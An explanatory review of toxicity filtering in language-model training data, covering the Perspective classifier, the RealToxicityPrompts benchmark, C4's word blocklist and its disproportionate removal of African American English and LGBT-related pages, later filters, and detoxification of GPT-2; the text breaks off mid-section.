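# Toxicity filtering of language-model training text in 2020–2021, and the classifier scores used to judge it

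## How toxicity in language models was measured in 2020 and 2021

Toxicity filtering is the removal of rude or abusive documents from a language model's training text, to make the model less likely to write such things itself. A training corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers usually use an automatic classifier to choose which ones to remove. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained several models on web text filtered with a classifier called Perspective. These models scored as less toxic on a standard test, which Perspective also graded. Interpreting the lower scores therefore requires knowing how the classifier and the test work.

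### Pretraining and loss

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building the model, developers run it over a large body of text, mostly web pages. After each batch, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that came next in the text receive a higher probability. To produce new text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

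Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss per token is the average over all the tokens in a text. The unfiltered model in DeepMind's experiment, with 1.4 billion parameters, has a loss of 2.40 on held-out pages from C4, a collection of about 365 million English web documents. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 9% for the right token. Assigning equal probability to each of the model's 32,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.4. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

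Training does not distinguish text worth imitating from the rest of the corpus. If the corpus contains insults, a model lowers its loss by giving insulting words a high probability where people tend to write them, so text sampled from the model will sometimes contain insults. This can happen even if the model has not stored any particular page.

### Perspective

To judge very large amounts of text for toxicity, most researchers used Perspective, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 for comment-section moderators. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. Perspective gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw has since changed the underlying model, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives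 31 December 2026 as the service's end date.

In 2020, Jigsaw's Perspective classifier was a convolutional neural network, a type of model that picks up short patterns of words. Jigsaw trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, which paid raters had labelled as toxic or not. The method goes back to a project with the Wikimedia Foundation, described in *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016). The project collected human labels for more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments and trained a classifier that did about as well as the pooled judgement of three crowd workers. Jigsaw meant Perspective to support human moderators and to give commenters feedback. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) lists fully automated moderation among the uses for which the classifier was not intended.

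Welbl and colleagues point out that the score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, so a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily nastier than one that scores 0.5. Researchers disagree about whether the score is a usable probability. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treated it as one because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) objects that Jigsaw calibrated them against a set of texts of which half were toxic, a mixture that no real corpus resembles. If 2% of the texts in a collection were toxic, and the classifier separated toxic from harmless texts as well as it does in the balanced set, fewer than 5% of the texts scoring 0.7 would be toxic.

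Hartmann and colleagues also found that Perspective's published definition of toxicity differs from the instructions given to the raters who labelled its training data. The definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but the instructions let raters label a comment toxic if it met either condition. Perspective therefore learned a somewhat broader notion of toxicity than the one researchers quote when they use it.

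### The RealToxicityPrompts test

Gehman and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, built the test that most later work adopted. They began with the OpenWebText Corpus, a public imitation of the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2. It holds about 8 million English pages that Reddit users had linked to in reasonably popular posts. The researchers cut the pages into sentences, dropped the very short and very long ones, and scored the rest with Perspective. Because toxic sentences are rare on the web, they took an equal number, 25,000, from each quarter of the scale (0–0.25 up to 0.75–1). They then split every sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as a prompt for a model to continue.

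Of the 99,016 prompts in the finished set, 21,744 score 0.5 or more and count as toxic. Half of the original sentences had scored that high, but the offensive words were usually in only one of the two halves. More than a third of the 77,272 "non-toxic" prompts are therefore openings of sentences that Perspective had scored as toxic when whole. These openings are harmless by themselves, but many suggest an offensive ending. One ends with the speaker starting to think that a woman is "full", and all five models in the original study completed it at least once with text that scored above 0.9. Results on the non-toxic prompts are thus weak evidence of how a model would behave on ordinary web text.

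The test runs as follows. A model writes 25 separate continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, drawing at every step from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Perspective scores each continuation without its prompt. Two numbers summarise the scores:

- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
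- **Probability of toxicity** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

On non-toxic prompts, the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a probability of toxicity of 48%. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 88%. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had similar probabilities of toxicity, 50% on non-toxic prompts and 87% on toxic ones, so size by itself made little difference. With no prompt, GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one flagged text in 25 tries.

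Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement on two small samples. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents, with a correlation of 0.83, but on only 80% of 100 texts written by GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.65. A drop is unsurprising because Jigsaw built the classifier for comments written by people, but it means that Perspective was less reliable on the kind of text it was used to score in the test. Welbl and colleagues also noticed that cutting continuations off after 20 tokens can split a word and leave a fragment such as "ass", which a classifier may flag.

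### What taking the worst of 25 does to a small rate

GPT-2's 48% probability of toxicity is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is flagged, so the share of all continuations that are flagged can be much lower. If each continuation independently has the same chance *p* of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in 25 is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>25</sup>. With *p* at 2%, that is 1 − 0.98<sup>25</sup>, or about 40%.

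| Chance that one continuation is flagged | Share of prompts with at least one flag in 25 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 12% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 20% | 99.6% |

Solving the formula for the rate per continuation gives about 2.6% for GPT-2's 48%, and about 8% for its 88% on toxic prompts. Both are minimum figures, because real prompts differ in how often they lead to flagged text. The probability of toxicity depends on how flagged continuations are spread across prompts as well as on how many there are. For example, a model might produce flagged text on only 4% of prompts, with half of its continuations of those prompts flagged. Its overall rate would be 2%, the same as in the worked example, but its probability of toxicity would be 4% instead of 40%.

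The score also responds unevenly to improvement. Halving the rate from 2% to 1% lowers the score from 40% to 22%, but halving it from 20% to 10% barely changes the score. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports the two original measures alongside a simpler one, the toxic fraction, which is the share of all continuations that the classifier flags.

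The worst case is still worth measuring because a product may serve the same model to a great many people. *GLaM* (2021), Google's report on one of its large models, describes even one toxic suggestion in a hundred as a serious problem for applications. But taking the worst of 25 continuations magnifies the classifier's mistakes as much as the model's. If Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations, a model that wrote only harmless text would still have a probability of toxicity of 22%. Expected maximum toxicity has the same weakness because it keeps only the highest of 25 scores, whether or not that score is correct.

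### From fine-tuning to filtering

To find out where the toxicity came from, Gehman and colleagues scored the documents in GPT-2's training text. They estimated that 4.3% of them, or about 340,000 of some 8 million, scored 0.5 or more, against 2.1% in the public imitation of that text. OpenAI had tried to exclude pages linked from sexually explicit and offensive sections of Reddit, yet at least 63,000 documents had also appeared in sections that Reddit later banned or restricted. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any text it received. If that limit already applied in 2020 and Gehman and colleagues submitted whole documents, the percentages describe only the beginnings of those documents.

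Comparisons between models also suggested a link between toxic training text and toxic output. GPT-1, an older OpenAI model trained on books, reached high toxicity scores in fewer unprompted generations than the other models did, and 9.1% of a sample of sentences from its books scored as toxic. This evidence is weak, because GPT-1 differs from the other models in more than its training text.

Better evidence came from an experiment in which the researchers trained the same model on different text. They fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of GPT-2 on about 150,000 documents from the lowest-scoring 2% of the OpenWebText Corpus, none of which scored above 0.032. They fine-tuned a second copy on the highest-scoring 2%, and a third on a random sample with a toxicity label at the start of each document. They also tried three methods that act only while the model generates text and don't change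 its parameters: raising the probability of harmless vocabulary, banning a list of swearwords and slurs, and PPLM, which uses a small toxicity classifier to push the model's internal state away from toxic text. The table gives the probability of toxicity for each method.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Fine-tuned on lowest-scoring documents | 9% | 23% | 59% |
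| Fine-tuned on highest-scoring documents | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Fine-tuned with toxicity labels | 26% | 44% | 84% |
| Harmless vocabulary favoured | 31% | 39% | 80% |
| Banned words | 27% | 43% | 81% |
| PPLM | 5% | 17% | 49% |

Fine-tuning on low-scoring text cut the rates far more than a list of banned words did, and fine-tuning on high-scoring text raised them. PPLM's rate was lower still, but the method was so slow that the researchers drew only ten continuations per prompt, on a tenth of the prompts. Drawing fewer continuations lowers a worst-case score by itself. If the rate were even across prompts, PPLM's 17% in ten draws would correspond to about 37% in 25, which is worse than the 23% for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on low-scoring text also did little harm to general ability. Perplexity on held-out pages from GPT-2's corpus rose from 18.04 to 18.57, an increase in loss of about 0.03.

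The fine-tuned model still had a toxicity rate of 23%, and 59% on toxic prompts. It had been trained on 150,000 mild documents after some 8 million others, several hundred thousand of them toxic according to Perspective. Gehman and colleagues wondered whether a model can ever fully forget its training data, and suggested that toxic examples might be especially hard to unlearn. If so, the remedy would be to filter all the pretraining text and train from scratch. Their results could not settle whether that would work, because every version they tested started from the same GPT-2. Testing it was the natural next experiment, but an expensive one, since each filtering threshold needs a complete pretraining run.

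The fine-tuning experiment used Perspective both to select the 150,000 documents and to score the resulting model. The same overlap makes the later experiments hard to interpret. Welbl and colleagues also used Perspective for both steps when they filtered C4, explaining that it matched the target of the automatic evaluation more closely than the other classifiers they might have used. This is a sensible way to find out how far filtering can lower the score. Hartmann and colleagues regard it as circular, because an error the classifier makes in selecting the text can look like success when the same classifier scores the model.

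If a classifier gives high scores to harmless sentences containing a certain word, as Perspective was known to do with some names for minority groups, a filter that uses it removes documents containing that word. The model trained on the remaining text uses the word less, so the classifier flags less of its output and the toxicity score falls, even though the model is no politer. Abuse that the classifier fails to recognise stays in the training text, and the test does not count it when the model reproduces it. A real reduction in rudeness would also lower the score, so the score alone cannot show how much of a fall comes from each cause. Separating the two takes evidence from outside the classifier, such as human judgements and the filtered model's loss on the kinds of text that the classifier tends to get wrong.

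## What C4's word list removed, and whether newer filters do the same

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective to filter C4, a corpus that had already passed through a cruder toxicity filter. The Google researchers who built C4 to train a model called T5 removed every page that contained any word from a blocklist of obscene and offensive terms. Those pages were therefore missing even when DeepMind trained its standard model on C4 without further toxicity filtering. A blocklist is easier to study than Perspective because researchers can rebuild the corpus without it and read the pages it removed.

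### The blocklist and the rebuilt corpus

The list came from Shutterstock, which sells stock images. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations, and chose words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" A false alarm does little harm there, since users can still type the word themselves. C4, however, removed any page that contained even one listed word, and the list includes "sex" as well as slurs.

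Google released the scripts for building C4 but not the corpus, and running them cost thousands of dollars. With their 2021 paper *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues published three versions of the corpus, including one made with every filter except the blocklist.

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages with no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
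| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

Most of the reduction came from other rules, such as dropping pages with fewer than five sentences and lines that do not end in a punctuation mark. The blocklist then removed 30 million documents, or 7.6% of those remaining, and 42 billion tokens, or 21%. The documents it removed were unusually long, averaging about 1,400 tokens (42 billion divided by 30 million), compared with about 430 for the documents that stayed. Dodge and colleagues do not report these averages, which are calculated from the totals.

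A rule that rejects a page for containing any one listed word tends to remove long pages more often than short ones. If every word had the same independent chance *p* of being on the list, a page of *n* words would contain at least one listed word with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at one in 10,000, that is about 4% for a page of 430 words, 13% for 1,400 words and 39% for 5,000. In practice listed words cluster on certain pages, so the chance rises more slowly with length, and some of the removed pages may have been long for unrelated reasons. Even so, a long medical article or court judgment contains many more words that could trigger removal than a short product description does.

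Filtering by proportion avoids much of this problem. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) notes that ROOTS, the corpus used to train the model BLOOM, excludes texts in which a high share of the words are associated with pornographic spam.

The blocklist also affected T5's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Google built it from the filtered English text, and it has no token for "sex", so it splits the word into "s" and "ex".

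### What the removed pages were about

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 documents removed by the blocklist into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the others contained hate speech, but there were also clusters about science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. If the sample is representative, about 20 million of the 30 million removed documents fell outside the sexual clusters. This shows that the list was a poor way to identify pornography, but it doesn't give a count of false positives, because a page in a cluster about gaming can still be abusive.

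The researchers then looked at identity terms. They searched for 22 sets of words naming a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, and calculated how strongly each was associated with removal. Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI = log [ P(mentioned and removed) / ( P(mentioned) × P(removed) ) ]

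The fraction equals the removal rate among documents that mention the term, divided by the removal rate among all documents. A term unrelated to removal has a PMI of zero. If the list removed 15.2% of the documents mentioning a term, twice the overall 7.6%, the PMI would be the logarithm of 2, or 0.69. Long documents are more likely to mention any given term and also more likely to contain a listed word, so a PMI somewhat above zero means little by itself. The ranking of the terms is more informative. Words for sexual orientation ("lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual") had the highest PMIs, well above those of words for racial and ethnic groups.

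One possible reason is that pornographic sites use several of these words as categories. Dodge and colleagues checked this by reading 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating, and since "sex" is on the list, the phrase "same-sex" was probably enough to remove them. With samples this small, the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay". Most of the removed pages mentioning these words were therefore the kind Google wanted to exclude, but a substantial minority were not. The samples contained only removed pages, so they can't be used to estimate what fraction of all harmless pages about gay and lesbian people C4 lost.

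### Removal by dialect

Dodge and colleagues also wanted to know whose writing the list had removed. They estimated the dialect of each page, because guessing its author's identity would have been impractical and, in their view, ethically questionable. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, with its own grammatical rules. In "I be tripping", "be" marks a habitual action. A statistical model gave every page a probability for each of four categories, and the researchers assigned the page to the most probable one.

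| Dialect label | Share of documents removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The list removed pages labelled AAE at nearly seven times the rate of White-aligned pages. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were labelled White-aligned, 0.07% AAE and 0.09% Hispanic-aligned. Since nearly all documents count as White-aligned, the overall removal rate should be close to the White-aligned rate of 6.2%, but the document totals give 7.6%. This discrepancy is small compared with the gap between dialects.

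Based on these results, Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web text. They argued that whether a word offends depends on who uses it and where, and that people can write hateful text without any listed word. They also predicted that models trained on text filtered this way would do worse on text by and about minorities, but their audit did not test this.

### How far to trust the dialect labels

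Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built the dialect model from a different kind of text, tweets. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* describes how they collected 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States had sent in 2013 with their location attached. They looked up the share of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in each sender's census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. They then fitted a model with four lists of word probabilities, one for each racial or ethnic group. The model assumes that people draw their words from the four lists in proportions close to those of their neighbourhoods, although any single message can depart from that. It does not use word order.

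The model works fairly well on tweets. Blodgett and colleagues tested it on 31 spellings that earlier research had linked to AAE pronunciation, and it associated 30 of them with the Black-aligned list. "Iont", for "I don't", was 931 times as probable in that list as elsewhere. Tweets by users whom the model placed firmly in the Black-aligned category also contained three grammatical constructions typical of AAE 9 to 14 times as often as tweets by White-aligned users.

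Applying the dialect model to web pages is riskier, and its Hispanic category is the weakest part. Blodgett and colleagues found Spanish words in the Asian category, and they left both categories out of their later analysis because they were unsure what the two captured. The 32% removal rate for Hispanic-aligned English depends on the Hispanic category.

The words that the model associated most strongly with AAE included disguised profanities such as "axx" and "bxtch". If swearing makes a page more likely to be labeled AAE and also triggers the blocklist, some of the 42% figure for AAE could come from the way the model assigns labels. The audit of C4 did not separate this effect from the removal of ordinary AAE.

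Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), who use the term African American Language for AAE, checked the labels by hand in *Data Caricatures*. Three annotators, native speakers with training in linguistics, read 1,054 pages that the dialect model had labelled AAE, about three-quarters of them from C4 and the rest from the pages the blocklist had removed. They looked for any recognisable feature of AAE, natural or not.

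| Probability of AAE according to the model | Pages in C4 | Share in which annotators found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

More than half of the labels were wrong, and the model was least reliable where it was most confident. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or of musicians' names that are spelled like AAE vocabulary, such as Lil Wayne. Others were in another variety, such as Hawaiian Creole. The table also covers only about 60,000 pages. Deas and colleagues counted 280,604 pages in C4 for which AAE was the most probable of the four categories, so the model gave AAE a probability below one half for most of them.

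Even pages that contained AAE features were often a poor record of how people speak. The annotators thought 51% of the ones they read from C4 were probably not written by native speakers, and most of these did not look human-written. Some came from companies imitating AAE on social media. At least 12% of the AAE-labelled pages in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with published rap lyrics.

These errors make the exact removal rate doubtful, but they do not overturn the finding that the blocklist removed AAE disproportionately. Deas and colleagues found 447,032 AAE-labelled pages in the version of C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%, close to the earlier 42%. Since both counts use the same dialect model, their agreement is not evidence that the labels are right. Better evidence comes from the annotators, who found AAE more often among the labelled pages that the blocklist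 had removed than among those it had kept. Within this set, then, the list removed real AAE at a higher rate than mislabelled text. A separate program that detects 17 grammatical features of AAE, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", found each one less often after filtering. Swearing alone would not produce that pattern, because the program looks for grammar, not offensive words.

Length does not explain the gap either. In another web corpus, RedPajama-v2, pages with a high AAE probability averaged 510 words or tokens (the paper does not specify which), compared with 785 for White-aligned pages. If C4 is similar, the any-word rule should have removed AAE pages less often.

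The comparison also leaves out pages that C4 lost before the blocklist ran. C4 kept a page only if a language detector gave it at least a 99% probability of being English, and Blodgett and colleagues had found that such detectors did worse on AAE-like tweets than on White-aligned ones. A lower threshold can reduce this loss. *Dolma* (2024), which describes a later open corpus of three trillion tokens, reports that at the corpus's 50% threshold, the detector recognised every document as English in a test on spoken and written English from nine countries.

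*AboutMe* offers a way to study filters without dialect labels. *AboutMe* (2024) groups web pages by the descriptions that their authors give of themselves.

### Newer corpora and quality filters

Later corpora contain about as little African American English as C4, and some contain much less. Deas and colleagues applied the dialect model to 12 English-language corpora, sampling the four largest.

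| Corpus | Documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, is at the top of the table, and FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational, is at the bottom. The blocklist's effect on C4 is modest by comparison. Even without it, only about one page in 900 would have been labeled AAE. The corpora also differ in their sources, so the table cannot show how much each filter contributed. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering, because everyday conversation in AAE is rarely published online.

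Researchers ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of AAE-labelled and White-aligned pages from RedPajama-v2. The set included a language detector, Dolma's toxicity classifier and a range of quality filters, which are meant to select well-written or informative pages. It did not include Perspective. Thirteen of the 16, including the toxicity classifier, gave AAE pages lower average scores than White-aligned pages, which makes their removal more likely. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that used Wikipedia as an example of good text.

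This result is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. The AAE sample consisted of pages that the dialect model gave an AAE probability of at least 0.8, but annotators had found AAE features in fewer than a third of such pages in C4. If many of the pages were lists of search terms, a quality filter would be right to mark them down. The test also compared average scores without applying the thresholds that developers use, so it does not measure removal rates. One of the exceptions, a classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia-like pages, nonetheless helped to select the first RedPajama corpus, which has one of the lowest shares of AAE in the table.

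A second test used text that was more reliably AAE, drawn from transcribed conversations, rap lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the filters scored the conversations above the other two sources, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. Filters thus tend to score ordinary speech above the kinds of AAE most common online. The test had no matching White-aligned conversations or tweets, so it could not measure bias between dialects.

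### Seven filters on the same sentences

Many developers do not publish enough about their filters for outsiders to test them. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and found eight approaches to harmful text, from blocklists and toxicity classifiers to hand-picked sources. Reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no such filter. Newer reports also tended to describe their methods in less detail than reports from a few years earlier.

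The two researchers chose seven filters that they could run or reproduce. They applied each filter to five samples of web pages from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents, and counted how many mentions of named people it removed. They took each person's gender and origin from Wikidata, the database connected with Wikipedia. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

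| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective (0.8 or more) | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
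| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

C4's blocklist removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men. Two of the classifiers removed far less text but had a larger imbalance. Dolma's classifier removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men, and profanity-check, an open-source tool that the makers of the Pile used, removed them at four times the rate. So replacing a word list with a classifier does not necessarily make a filter more even-handed.

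Some of the difference reflects the purpose of the filters. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters and word lists removed, and a developer may reasonably want to exclude pornography. Other removals look like errors. "Dick", one of the most common matches for C4's blocklist, is also a man's name, and the slur list often matched the phrase "married to".

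Perspective treated the four groups almost equally. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and classifiers all remove women more than men, but for Perspective the difference between Western men and women is about four mentions in an average sample, too few to support a conclusion. Perspective flagged only 459 sentences, against 2,649 for Dolma's classifier, partly because the researchers set the threshold at 0.8 instead of the usual 0.5. The experiment used sentences that name well-known people and did not test how Perspective handles dialect, or words such as "gay" and "Muslim".

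The two quality filters removed more mentions of men, and they were poor at removing toxic text. The filter based on Wikipedia discarded 15% of all sentences but kept more than 90% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. The one based on OpenWebText discarded 45% and kept 69% of the flagged sentences. Both filters were therefore more likely to keep a flagged sentence than an average one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also cites earlier research in which filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

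### Transgender people and other groups

The follow-up audit *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on web sentences mentioning a gender or a region of origin. The mentions included words for groups as well as named individuals. C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of mentions of transgender people and 48.5% of mentions of cisgender (not transgender) people. It also flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men. Dolma's classifier had no such bias against transgender people, flagging 20.5% of mentions of them and 23.0% of mentions of cisgender people. HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, flagged almost no mentions of either group.

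The percentages are high because the researchers calculated them only on sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They are useful for comparing groups but do not show what share of all mentions a filter would remove. They are also inconsistent, because the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%. If every sentence has at least one flag, the rates should add up to at least 100%. The difference between the blocklist and Dolma's classifier is probably large enough to remain after correcting an error of this kind, but the exact rates are uncertain.

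Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so this figure does not estimate how often filters are wrong in general. It also depends heavily on the personal judgement of only two annotators.

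### An open classifier for historical text

Some developers have tried classifiers that react less to individual words. DeepMind used Google's SafeSearch, which mainly targets pornography, instead of a word list to filter the corpus behind its Gopher model. Arnett and colleagues built an open classifier called Celadon for Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text, much of it from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Filters made for the modern web did badly on this material. One classifier the team tried gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". In one set of old newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

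To train Celadon, the researchers had the language model Llama 3.1 rate two million passages in nine languages. Llama gave each passage a score from 0 to 3 for violence and for each of four kinds of prejudice: racial or national, sexual, religious, and against disabled people. The instructions set a high threshold for toxicity and told Llama to look for biased ideas instead of offensive words. The researchers then trained Celadon, a much smaller model, to reproduce the ratings, using about 640,000 of the passages. Celadon can process 100,000 passages in five minutes, compared with nearly three and a half hours for Llama on the same hardware.

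Celadon agreed with Llama on 80% to 98.5% of the passages held back from training, depending on the category of toxicity. Much of that agreement arises because most passages score 0, which is easy to guess. A weighted accuracy that corrects for this ranged from 70% to 75%. Both figures measure agreement with Llama, whose instructions the researchers had refined against only 15 passages rated by people. The evaluation reports results by category but not by dialect, so it doesn't show whether Celadon would keep more harmless AAE than C4's blocklist did.

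## Detoxifying GPT-2 and the source of the classifier's errors

Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on filtered text would do worse on writing by and about minorities. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found damage of this kind in GPT-2, although they did not filter its original training text. They took the finished medium-sized model and made it less toxic in four ways:

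- **Fine-tuning** on comments that people had labelled non-toxic.
- **PPLM**, the classifier-based steering method that Gehman and colleagues had also tested.
- **GeDi**, which combines GPT-2's probabilities for the next token with those of a second, smaller language model trained on non-toxic text.
- **Output filtering**, which generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

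*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) cites the study as evidence about detoxifying training datasets. That is misleading, because only the first of the study's four methods trained GPT-2 further, and it did so after pretraining. All four relied on Civil Comments, a Jigsaw collection of online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. Xu and colleagues dropped the comments on which annotators disagreed most.

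### Perplexity on dialect and identity terms

Xu and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on tweets. To compare dialects, they used pairs of tweets with the same meaning from *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (Groenwold, Ou and colleagues, 2020). Groenwold's team had selected 2,019 tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model rated at least 99.9% likely to be AAE, and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them in standard English. Native AAE speakers judged that the rewrite kept the original meaning in 90% of 156 sampled pairs. To test identity terms, Xu and colleagues collected 1,000 tweets containing any of 26 words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Mexican", using Perspective to exclude toxic tweets.

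Detoxification raised perplexity most on toxic tweets, as intended, but also raised it on non-toxic ones, and more for tweets in AAE or with identity terms than for those in White-aligned English. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with identity terms. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it rose by 0.74 and 1.46 per token respectively, about twice as much for the tweets with identity terms.

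The researchers also varied the strength of GeDi's detoxification. Unmodified GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on AAE tweets as on White-aligned ones. At the strongest setting they plotted, the ratio was almost 400, which means the difference in loss had grown from about 1.1 to 6.0 per token. Perplexity can rise sharply when a model gives a few tokens almost no chance, so the ratio of 400 may reflect GeDi's avoidance of particular words more than its handling of the dialect as a whole. GeDi's default setting made perplexity nearly infinite, and the main comparison used one-hundredth of that strength.

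Some of the increase probably comes from the difference between the online comments the methods learned from and the tweets used in the tests, rather than from bias. This difference affects the dialect comparison less, since each AAE tweet has a White-aligned counterpart with the same meaning. The identity tweets have no such counterparts, and their topics may account for part of the difference between 2.1 and 4.3. But using Perspective to choose harmless tweets probably hid some of the damage. The test left out any harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flagged, and a detoxified model is most likely to handle those badly.

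### What crowdworkers preferred

Output filtering leaves GPT-2's probabilities unchanged, so perplexity cannot measure its side effects. Xu and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers to compare generated text. They used the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 White-aligned tweets as prompts. For each prompt, workers saw one continuation from unmodified GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version, and chose which was less toxic, more fluent, more relevant and closer in style to the prompt. Three workers judged each example.

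Workers found all four versions less toxic than GPT-2, but all except the fine-tuned one less fluent. More than 80% judged GeDi less relevant to the prompt. Quality was consistently lower on AAE prompts. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for relevance only half as often on AAE prompts as on White-aligned ones. GeDi continued the AAE version of one tweet, about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

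Welbl and colleagues caution that comparing continuations in this way can magnify minor changes to text that was already non-toxic. Workers choose the less toxic continuation but don't indicate how much less toxic it is, so preferring one harmless sentence to another counts as much as preferring a harmless sentence to a slur. They instead had people rate each continuation separately, which lets them estimate how often a model is toxic. The same objection applies to the votes on fluency and relevance, which do not measure how much worse the text became. The objection matters less for the contrast between dialects, since workers judged both sets of prompts in the same way. Welbl and colleagues also found a larger loss on AAE than on White-aligned English in their own models, which they trained on filtered text from the start.

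### From biased labels to a biased model

Xu and colleagues explain the damage by errors in the labelled comments, which reach the language model in four steps:

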